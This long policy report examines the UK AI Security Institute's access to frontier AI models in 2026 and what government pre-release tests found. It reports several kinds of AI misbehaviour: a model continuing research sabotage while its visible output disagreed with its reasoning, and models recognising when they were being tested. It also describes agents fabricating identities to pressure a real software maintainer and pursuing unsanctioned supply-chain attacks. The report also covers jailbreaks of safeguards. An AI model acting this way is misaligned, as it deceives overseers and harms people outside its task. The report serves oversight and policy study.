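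Why Anthropic withheld the model is less certain. ITPro asked the company but had received no answer by publication. Anthropic gave a partial explanation in its announcement of Mythos 5.1, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Anthropic would hardly need to coordinate this with the government if the decision were purely its own. It had also agreed in the July terms to coordinate on future models, which likewise suggests government involvement. The British officials who spoke of a shift among American companies were therefore probably describing, at least in part, the effect of US government policy.

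Commentators disagreed about whether this was a one-off or the start of a trend. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called it "just the start of what is to come" and said that a British AI strategy relying on AISI for more than another two years was "unserious". According to The Next Web, the next launch would settle the matter. If AISI received Anthropic's next frontier model before release, Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception.

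### What the European Union received

On 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks. Anthropic had released the model to its partners three months earlier, so ENISA's access was limited and came only after deployment. AISI had been running the model since at least July and had probably seen it before its launch. According to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web, ENISA still didn't have Mythos 5.1, which fits what de Zoete told MPs.

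The EU, unlike Britain, has a law on frontier models, but the powers under it belong to the European Commission's AI Office. ENISA is a separate body, so its slow progress doesn't show what the AI Office could obtain by using those powers. ENISA's case does show that a public body from outside the United States could receive a Mythos model more than two months after Lutnick had described Mythos 5 as confined to American organisations.

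### The September request

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham was in New York that day to meet Trump, and during the trip he proposed that AISI play a leading role in AI safety worldwide. The previous week his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had said that Britain "needs access" to American and Chinese models to protect itself and regulate properly (LBC, *The UK 'needs access' to US and Chinese AI models*).

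Two days after the launches, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior administration official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Asked why, the official said that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

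Politico's sources were an unnamed person familiar with the matter and the senior official, also unnamed, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The next day, an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government's public statement praised its close work with Washington and the companies and did not dispute the story. Because sources in both governments agree, the request very likely happened, but none of these reports gives its exact wording or date.

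According to Stan, Anthropic would not discuss the request with Politico, OpenAI would not discuss it with Bloomberg, and the White House did not reply to either outlet.

It is also uncertain which models the request affected. ITPro linked it to the three models of 22 September and called this a second blow to AISI within a month, but neither company confirmed that AISI had gone without access to them. All three had been released by the time the story broke, so AISI could presumably test them as a customer would. It might still have lacked time to test them before launch and any special version with reduced safeguards.

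The link between Mythos 5.1's restriction and the request is an inference. Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. The wording of Anthropic's announcement makes that plausible, but the model came out more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, and the July terms could explain the restriction equally well.

The official's claim about "every new frontier model" seems at odds with AISI's access to Fable 5 before its release in June and GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. Both could be consistent with the policy if American testers went first and finished early enough to leave AISI some time before launch. If so, the policy governed the order of testing, and AISI's turn hadn't come by the time Mythos 5.1 launched. Alternatively, the policy may have been newer, or less consistently applied, than the official suggested. Business Standard described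 the request as a change in US policy, and the British officials it quoted played down the likely impact.

### The October reversal

On 12 October the British government announced that AISI would continue to test the most powerful models before release. Narayan said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep this access (Stan, 2026, *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The Telegraph, which broke the story, reported that he had lobbied for the change, but Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles.

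He told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. Pressed on whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution seems fair, since the arrangement had broken down and been repaired within six weeks.

Stan's account of the announcement includes no quotes from American officials or either company. Stan describes the outcome as a reversal of the move that put White House checks first, but Narayan's assurance would also be true if American agencies still tested every model first and AISI got it later, before the public did. If the American review took up most of the weeks before a launch, AISI might have only a few days left. Conner's article the next day still listed sharing with foreign governments as an open question, so the British announcement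 hadn't settled the matter for an informed American observer.

The announcement also left unclear whether AISI has now received Mythos 5.1, because its promise covered only future releases. Stan repeated a Bloomberg report that Anthropic "did not share its Mythos model with the institute". This can only refer to Mythos 5.1, since AISI had already published tests of Mythos Preview and had run Mythos 5.

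The table sets out the public evidence on AISI's access to the main models of the year.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI have it before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April, to selected organisations | Yes, according to ministers | Narayan in the Commons; possibly also the minister in the Lords |
| Fable 5 | 9 June, to the public | Yes | Minister in the Lords |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June, to selected organisations | Probably; AISI was using it by late July | Minister in the Lords; eWeek |
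| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to American organisations | No | De Zoete's letter; Anthropic's announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Around early September, to the public | Yes | De Zoete's letter; Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unconfirmed | Unnamed officials described a request to withhold new models |

### After the reversal

Narayan's announcement did not reassure Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. In its report of 18 November, five weeks later, the committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. It listed the lack of legal powers to obtain models among ten critical gaps in Britain's arrangements.

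At the end of November, Burnham was still relying on persuasion. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November and planned to call OpenAI's chief executive, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Two days later he told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage their risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reported that he was asking the companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which gives more governments an interest in whether AISI gets access to the models.

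It isn't publicly established whether AISI received the frontier models released in November before their launch.

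## What have government tests before release found, and what did they change?

Government testers have repeatedly found ways past the safeguards of leading models, and companies have fixed many of these flaws. In 2026, AISI measured a rise in models' hacking ability that surprised its staff. No published account shows a government test delaying or stopping a release.

### The first joint tests and the safeguard work of 2025

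In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each evaluation centred on a single launch, but in 2025 the work became more continuous. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began attacking the company's protections against biological misuse that May. AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. The two teams met about once a week, through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

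AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer most or all forbidden requests. OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only models, the reasoning of its monitoring program, prototype safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, and set-ups in which testers could switch off individual protections. It also suspended the system that bans suspicious accounts.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing its software, correcting how it enforced its rules, or retraining its filters, depending on the report. It did not say how long the repairs took. It also pointed out that real attackers lack AISI's access and would have found some of the failures much harder to reach. The number of reports therefore probably overstates how exposed the public was.

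CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites and a computer for a customer. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the customer on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

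The repair was impressively fast, but CAISI tested the product by attacking it after its release. It had used its early access to learn how the system was built.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers about a year of similar work. Both institutes tested several versions of the company's filters, including filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and found flaws before and after release. Anthropic patched some of these individually. It restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have left related attacks open. It was still using another recent jailbreak to improve its defences when it published. Anthropic did not report the total number of flaws or any repair times.

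By the end of 2025, AISI had some evidence that safeguards were getting harder to beat. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still found a way past every system they tested. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the increase came from AISI's reports and how much from the companies' other work. OpenAI, for example, counted more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards.

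The evidence for these repairs is less independent than it looks, because the government documents rely largely on the companies' accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic published those accounts on the same day. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that it had received non-public tools and safeguard details, but referred readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST (2025) cited the same posts as evidence of "concrete security improvements". Even AISI's view that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger comes from OpenAI's account. The basic facts are probably right, since either institute could have objected, but only the organisations that did the work have judged how much it helped.

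### Hacking tests of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5

AISI's simpler hacking tests require a model to break into a single system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to link many steps together. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an industrial control system.

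AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also expected the model to do better with a larger computing budget.

Soon afterwards, the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise on The Last Ones could be luck, but the model had never completed Cooling Tower before. Testing one version before release can therefore miss improvements in a later version with the same name.

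OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains weren't limited to one model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Anthropic then gave AISI early versions of Mythos 5 and published the institute's conclusions in its own *System Card* (2026) for the model. AISI judged Mythos 5 about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts but did not complete Cooling Tower. On "Doing Life", a newer range with some basic defences, it reached step 21 of 23. No model had yet finished that range.

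Anthropic had found a larger improvement in one of its own tests, which measured how often a model could turn known browser flaws into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 70.8%. These results are compatible with AISI's, because the browser test measures one skill and the ranges measure whether a model can complete a whole operation. The difference shows why a second tester with different tests is useful even when the developer tests thoroughly.

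### Would Mythos 5 sabotage research, and could anyone tell?

Before the release of Mythos 5, AISI also tested whether the model would undermine AI safety research if a company used it as a research assistant. In one set of tests, AISI gave the model an ordinary research task. In the other, AISI gave the model a record in which it appeared to have already started sabotaging the work, and watched what the model did next.

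Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research in the first set. In the second, it actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. AISI called the increase noteworthy but was unsure what it meant for real use, because a model might never encounter such a record outside a test.

AISI then compared the model's private reasoning with what it told the user. This matters for monitoring because a model may reason about sabotage and then present its work as harmless. When Mythos 5 continued the sabotage and the record included earlier reasoning about it, the reasoning and the output disagreed in 69% of cases. The rate was 68% for Mythos Preview, 15% for Opus 4.7 and zero for Opus 4.8. In an earlier round, AISI had found a rate of 65% for Mythos Preview and couldn't explain it.

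A company that checked only the model's answers would therefore risk missing most of these cases. Reading the chain of thought as well would give it a much better chance of catching them, as long as the reasoning stays readable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote denser reasoning with more jargon than earlier models did.

AISI also had to find out whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test. Anthropic gave AISI non-public access to the probabilities the model assigned to certain words, which AISI used to make the scenarios more realistic. Mythos 5 never mentioned being tested in the first set of tests and did so in only 1.3% of the second. But when AISI gave it pairs of real records and artificial copies and asked it to tell them apart, it was right 84% of the time, more often than any earlier model AISI had compared. The new method made the model mention being tested less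 often, but AISI couldn't be confident that this made the model's good behaviour more representative of real use.

None of this changed Anthropic's overall judgement that the risk of serious harm from its models acting on their own was very low, though higher than before Mythos Preview.

AISI had warned that its tests covered only one route to harm, research sabotage. In the July incident, when AISI's test agents acted against real people, Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). OpenAI, whose models were also involved, noted that AISI had switched off the cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. Customers would not normally use the models without these filters, but the behaviour still occurred, and the June tests had not looked for it.

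The AI Security Institute (AISI) later built a simulation of supply-chain attacks. On 28 September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but the model was already on sale when this report came out.

### Fable 5 goes on sale before the test is finished

AISI received the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards before the launch on 9 June. Within a few hours, its testers had found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. They were still trying to get it to complete long tasks reliably when Anthropic released the model.

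AISI called these interim results from a "compressed testing window". It cautioned that the results didn't measure how strong Fable 5's safeguards were compared with other models' safeguards, because it had needed time to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

Anthropic wrote in the same report that it expected its filters to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". AISI's partial success in a few hours casts doubt on that expectation but doesn't quite refute it, because the most damaging uses still hadn't worked reliably. Anthropic launched the model, called its safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible to break, and said it would keep working with AISI to improve them.

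Three days later the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, reportedly after Amazon researchers got past its safeguards. Public accounts don't show whether the researchers and AISI had found related weaknesses. But AISI had warned Anthropic before launch about the general kind of failure that later contributed to the model's withdrawal, and Anthropic had released the model without waiting for AISI to finish its test.

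### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI worked on it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI had planted a route for the attacker in its earlier ranges but planted none in this one. A model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research section.

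Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. At the 95% confidence level, 12 successes in 12 runs are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but a model with that rate would still be a very reliable attacker.

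The time reported in headlines, five hours and 18 minutes, was for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At the median, the newer model was nearly three times as fast and cost about 60% less.

AISI saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The researchers concluded that both models met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, according to News' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). It covers models that can independently develop and carry out new attack strategies against protected targets. The result gave the public outside support for a judgement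 they would otherwise have had to take from OpenAI.

The institute attached several caveats:

- It switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection but no security team watching it, human or AI.
- AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates.
- The network was small, had no real users and made no use of cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.
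- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

The setup error matters most for interpreting the headlines. The models began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold, so the runs show what the models can do inside a network but provide little evidence of how well they can break into one. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

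The results could also be too low. Help Net Security noted that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve performance, and AISI regarded the results as a minimum. In April, AISI had said that a range without defences could no longer distinguish between the best models. It had since made some progress on this problem, but a range that two models solve every time cannot distinguish between those two.

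### Which findings came before release?

An institute may obtain a result before release but publish it later, so the table lists the two dates in separate columns. It also includes tests whose timing is unclear from the public record.

| Test | When the testing took place | When the public learned the result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, by AISI and CAISI | Before release | Weeks after release |
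| OpenAI's biological safeguards, by AISI | Before and during two launches | September 2025, after both launches |
| ChatGPT Agent's security, by CAISI | Preparation before release; attacks after | September 2025, after release |
| Anthropic's filters, by AISI and CAISI | Before and after release | September 2025 |
| Mythos Preview's hacking, by AISI | No dates given for the runs | Six days after the announcement |
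| GPT-5.5's hacking, by AISI | Not stated | Spring 2026 |
| Mythos 5's hacking and sabotage, by AISI | Before release | Release day |
| Fable 5's cyber safeguards, by AISI | Before release, but unfinished | Release day |
| GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, by AISI | Not stated | Weeks after release |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, by AISI | Not stated | About three months after release |
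| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, by AISI | A pre-release version; no dates given for the runs | About two weeks after release |

OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-launch version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. So AISI probably ran the tests before release, but it could have tested that version afterwards.

In this table, customers got AISI's findings on launch day only for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because Anthropic included them in its report.

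### What the findings changed

The best-documented effect of government testing is that companies repaired their safeguards. It is harder to show that they wouldn't have found the same flaws themselves or through other testers. A public competition offering rewards for jailbreaks of Fable 5 allows a rough comparison. By 5 June, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated took around 1,000 hours. They had found no universal jailbreak and only two methods that worked on particular tasks, whereas AISI's attackers made progress within hours.

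This suggests that AISI's specialists find things a large crowd misses. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the competition used similar safeguards on an older model and required participants to complete whole tasks, while AISI's first success involved only single questions.

There is much less evidence that government tests changed the terms of a release. Anthropic said outside testers' input contributes to its launch decisions, but didn't identify one that AISI had changed. It attributed the restrictions on Mythos Preview to the model's hacking ability, which it had measured itself. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter protections against high-risk hacking requests and required extra checks for wider access, but AISI isn't credited for those terms in the public accounts. OpenAI gave its own standards as the reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

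A company might find it awkward to admit that a government changed its plans, so some influence could be hidden. Still, Anthropic released Fable 5 without waiting for a government test to finish, even though the results so far were worrying.

Warnings to defenders are easy to document, but it's hard to tell who acted on them. After the Mythos Preview tests, ministers wrote to British business leaders. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reported AISI's estimate that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. The government recommended the same precautions as for ordinary cyberattacks.

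After Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. But he noted that the results did not prove that AI could reliably defeat any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He acknowledged that none of his advice was new, but the test made it more urgent and gave security staff a concrete result to show their boards.

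Haigh estimated that open-weight models were four to six months behind the frontier and expected them to match the two Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. GPT-6 Astra was released in early September, so the first open-weight model with that ability could arrive between early January and early March. Defenders who first heard about the results on 1 December would then have between five weeks and three months to prepare.

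AISI also informed ministers before it informed the public. TRT Haber reported that AISI shared the Zero Energy findings with Prime Minister Burnham before his 30 November statement about keeping people in control of AI. This does not show that the findings changed what he said or decided.

All these conclusions rest on an incomplete record, because the public can read detailed findings for only some of the models AISI has tested. If a company refused to fix a flaw, or a test missed an ability that users later discovered, neither the company nor the institute would have much reason to publicise it. Companies sometimes publish unwelcome results, as Anthropic did with the sabotage figures and the Fable 5 jailbreak. But outsiders don't know how many findings remain private, so they can't calculate how often developers act on what the institutes tell them.

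### The Grok objection

In the House of Commons on 20 May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review Britain's voluntary approach.

According to Westminster Brief's transcript, Narayan answered that some of those cases were already illegal and that the government would continue to enforce the law. He didn't use the obvious defence that the images were outside the scope of AISI's tests. The published tests concentrate on hacking, biological weapons and models acting against instructions, so a good result would show little about whether an image generator would undress someone in a photograph.

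That defence is only partly convincing. AISI's remit has included child sexual abuse since February 2025, so it can't treat all sexual imagery as outside its scope. That argument is stronger for images of adults, but the harm was still serious, and the public could reasonably expect a government testing programme to have looked for it.

Dodds's example also assumes that AISI tested the relevant version of Grok before release, which the public record doesn't establish. If AISI did test it, either the tests didn't cover this use or xAI didn't act on the findings. Otherwise, the case shows what can happen when a company releases a model without such tests, but it isn't evidence of how well they work.

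## What can an institute no longer do when access is missing or late?

Google gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after putting it on sale, so AISI could not test it before then. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, which left AISI without access, and nobody has said publicly whether AISI has received the model since.

An institute that gets a model late can still run all its tests, but the results can't affect the launch. If it never gets the model, it has to infer the model's capabilities from similar models or from the developer's account. The table compares the effects of late and missing access on six of AISI's tasks.

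| Task | Access only after release | No access |
|---|---|---|
| Advising the developer | Too late to change the launch, but in time for repairs to a hosted model | Only lessons from earlier models |
| Checking company claims | Customers rely on the claim in the meantime | No check of this model |
| Warning defenders | Starts when attackers already have the model | Depends on rival models and trends |
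| Briefing ministers | Late, but eventually complete | Good on general trends, poor on this model |
| Informing the public | Some delay, which is common anyway | The public has only the company's account |
| Setting standards | Almost no effect | Gradual loss of experience and authority |

Without access to Mythos 5.1, AISI could still use the publicly available Fable 5.1. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the two share an underlying model, but Fable 5.1 blocks some of the sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that vetted users of Mythos 5.1 can do. AISI could therefore study the underlying model, but only with safeguards on the abilities it most needs to measure.

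### Advising the developer and checking its claims

Late advice is still useful when the developer hosts the model. CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent after its release, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Google could have repaired Gemini 2.5 Pro the same way, but after release it could no longer delay the launch or redesign the safeguards before anyone relied on them.

Without access, an institute can still pass on what it learned from the previous model. In its July cyber tests, AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them, according to Ticong. In one case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting harmful code. Anthropic said failures in both security controls and model behaviour had contributed. It tightened its containment and monitoring and paused some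 external cyber evaluations.

AISI's findings about one model can therefore improve how a company handles the next. But AISI couldn't tell Anthropic whether Mythos 5.1 behaved better. Ticong reported that in Anthropic's own assessment, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The company cautioned that this test does not predict behaviour in the real world.

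A drop from 80% to 30% could mean that training had made the model safer, or that the model had become better at recognising simulations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but by October they disagreed about whether better training or awareness of being tested explained why newer models behaved better. An institute can't contribute much to that argument about a model it has never run.

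Incomplete access can also leave a claim unchecked. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, told Narayan in July 2026 that AISI had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the MPs more detail, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Both could be right, since AISI could have measured the model's abilities thoroughly without seeing the finished safeguards.

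### Warning defenders and briefing ministers

A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, two ministers warned business leaders that AISI had found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*). Anthropic had not put the model on public sale, so without the company's cooperation AISI could not have tested it, and the ministers would have had to rely on Anthropic's own claims about its cyber capabilities.

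If a model does go on public sale and the institute gets it late, defenders lose their head start. How much this matters depends on how quickly they can make repairs. Narayan said in October that the government's central monitoring service had cut the time needed to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, The Tribune reported in *Build machines that serve us*. Three weeks' notice is enough for two rounds of repairs at the new speed, but less than half of one round at the old speed. Late testing therefore hurts fast defenders more than slow ones. Organisations with old equipment probably can't match the eight-day figure, so early notice would help them less.

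A limited release keeps the model from most attackers as well as from the institute. British defenders therefore probably lost less from AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 than they would have from a similar gap in testing a public model. That protection lasts only until someone steals the model, a partner misuses it or the developer widens access, which Anthropic said it was working to do. Defenders most need AISI to get the model before then.

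On 8 July, Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that AISI had evaluated "all the core frontier models" recently produced by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, but less than eight weeks later ministers could no longer claim full coverage.

How much this matters depends on what ministers need to know. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra at about the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, so it could still tell them roughly how well the best models could hack. But if investigators suspected that someone had used Mythos 5.1 in an attack, AISI could not say from its own tests whether the model was capable of it. The national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, with which AISI shares its findings, would also lack this information unless American colleagues provided it.

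### Informing the public and setting standards

Late access is a smaller loss for the public than for the developer, because AISI has usually published its findings after release even when it tested a model beforehand. The loss is greater when an institute gets no access at all. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, and The New York Times reported that security experts widely cited its findings.

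According to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, without such a test outsiders have only the companies' own claims and classified American assessments, and governments don't want to depend on either. The American review framework is also secret, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that prominent organisations on the left and right asked the Trump administration to publish it. A secret review by an ally can't provide the "publicly accountable evaluations" that AISI's founding document promised.

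Missing or late access affects work on standards least, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) can develop most of its methods on models that anyone can use. Institutes can also agree on best practice and share software without unreleased models. In July 2026, their international network met in Seoul to continue drawing up best practice for evaluations. AISI says it has also released free software for other testers, including a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough.

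An institute that sets testing standards needs to know when a test has stopped working. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow cyber tests on every attempt, so those tests could no longer show how capable it was. An institute without access to the model might have kept recommending a test that was too easy for the best models.

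Access also brings influence, as shown by other countries' interest in AISI after it tested Mythos Preview. There are rival proposals for who should set the rules. OpenAI's chief executive has called for a US-led standards forum, and the head of Google DeepMind has supported an American standards body. AISI's main advantage over a new body is its experience with the latest models, and that experience would lose value if AISI were excluded for long.

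### How quickly knowledge goes out of date

If a measured ability doubles every *D* months, and the newest model an institute has tested is *L* months behind the newest model in existence, then the newest model in existence scores 2^(*L*/*D*) times as high on that measure as the one the institute tested.

| Delay (*L*) | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
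| 3 weeks | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 8.0 | 10.1 |

A three-week delay makes little difference at any of these rates. Long exclusions are much worse, because doubling the delay squares the factor by which an institute falls behind. Faster progress also makes the same delay more harmful. A six-month delay at the newest rate leaves an institute further behind than a year's delay did when ability doubled every eight months.

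The first two rates are AISI's earlier and later estimates, as Kendall and Jarvis gave them in their April 2026 letter. METR reported the 3.6-month rate in November 2026 for tasks that are mostly software work.

Both organisations measure a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of a task, not the time the AI spends on it, which is usually several times shorter. AISI's published cyber trend uses an 80% success rate, and METR's 3.6-month figure uses 50%. By AISI's measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

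The ministers' four-month figure also slightly simplifies the evidence. AISI wrote in May that its February estimate was 4.7 months, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since outperformed that trend. If the doubling time were 4.7 months, a six-month delay would leave a gap of about 2.4 times instead of 2.8 times.

Nobody should treat the figures in the table as measurements of danger, for several reasons:

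- The tests include few long tasks. AISI had only six that would take a person eight hours or more. METR had 31, but had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest.
- The uncertainty about a single model can be nearly as large as the gap. Even after METR improved its tests in January, the upper bound for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, according to METR (2026).
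- AISI caps the computing its agents may use so that it can compare models over time. This makes the best models look weaker than they are.
- Ability often improves in jumps. A three-month delay could cost an institute nothing, or it could mean missing a Mythos Preview.

The length of the tasks a model can complete also has no fixed relation to the harm it can do. The newsletter Understanding AI calculated that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times as long as GPT-2 could (three hours instead of two seconds), but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 5,400 times as dangerous.

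AI may improve more slowly at real work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam argued in November 2026 that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally showed much shorter time horizons than the benchmarks. He wrote that OpenAI's internal figure at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If the same is true of hacking, the table overstates what an institute loses through delay. But his argument is about company research, and a test network with a clear goal may be more like a cyberattack than like a research project.

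For Mythos 5.1, the delay was nearly three months if the latest Anthropic model AISI had access to was the one released on 9 June. The formula gives a gap of about 1.6 or 1.7 at the two faster rates. But AISI had also tested GPT-6 Astra, so its knowledge of the industry as a whole was hardly out of date. The gap would have been much more serious if OpenAI had also withheld its model.

### Working on goodwill

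An institute that depends on a company's goodwill has reason to soften its criticism, accept poor terms and keep quiet when the company refuses access. A quarrel over one report could also put more at risk than access to the next model, because an institute may have other kinds of access to lose. AISI, for example, has run test attacks on the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally.

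AISI's publications suggest that it isn't afraid of offending companies. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that in early August 2026, AISI said Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents had shown "novel and potentially deceptive" behaviour in its tests. On 28 September, four days after reports that the White House wanted new models kept from AISI, it published its critical findings on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. In October, it published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 had misbehaved.

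This evidence has limits. AISI may have had little choice about disclosing the July incident, because the agents had acted against real people during its own test. Outsiders also can't see reports that AISI toned down or never published. Still, an institute that wanted to protect its access could easily have held back the September finding for a few weeks.

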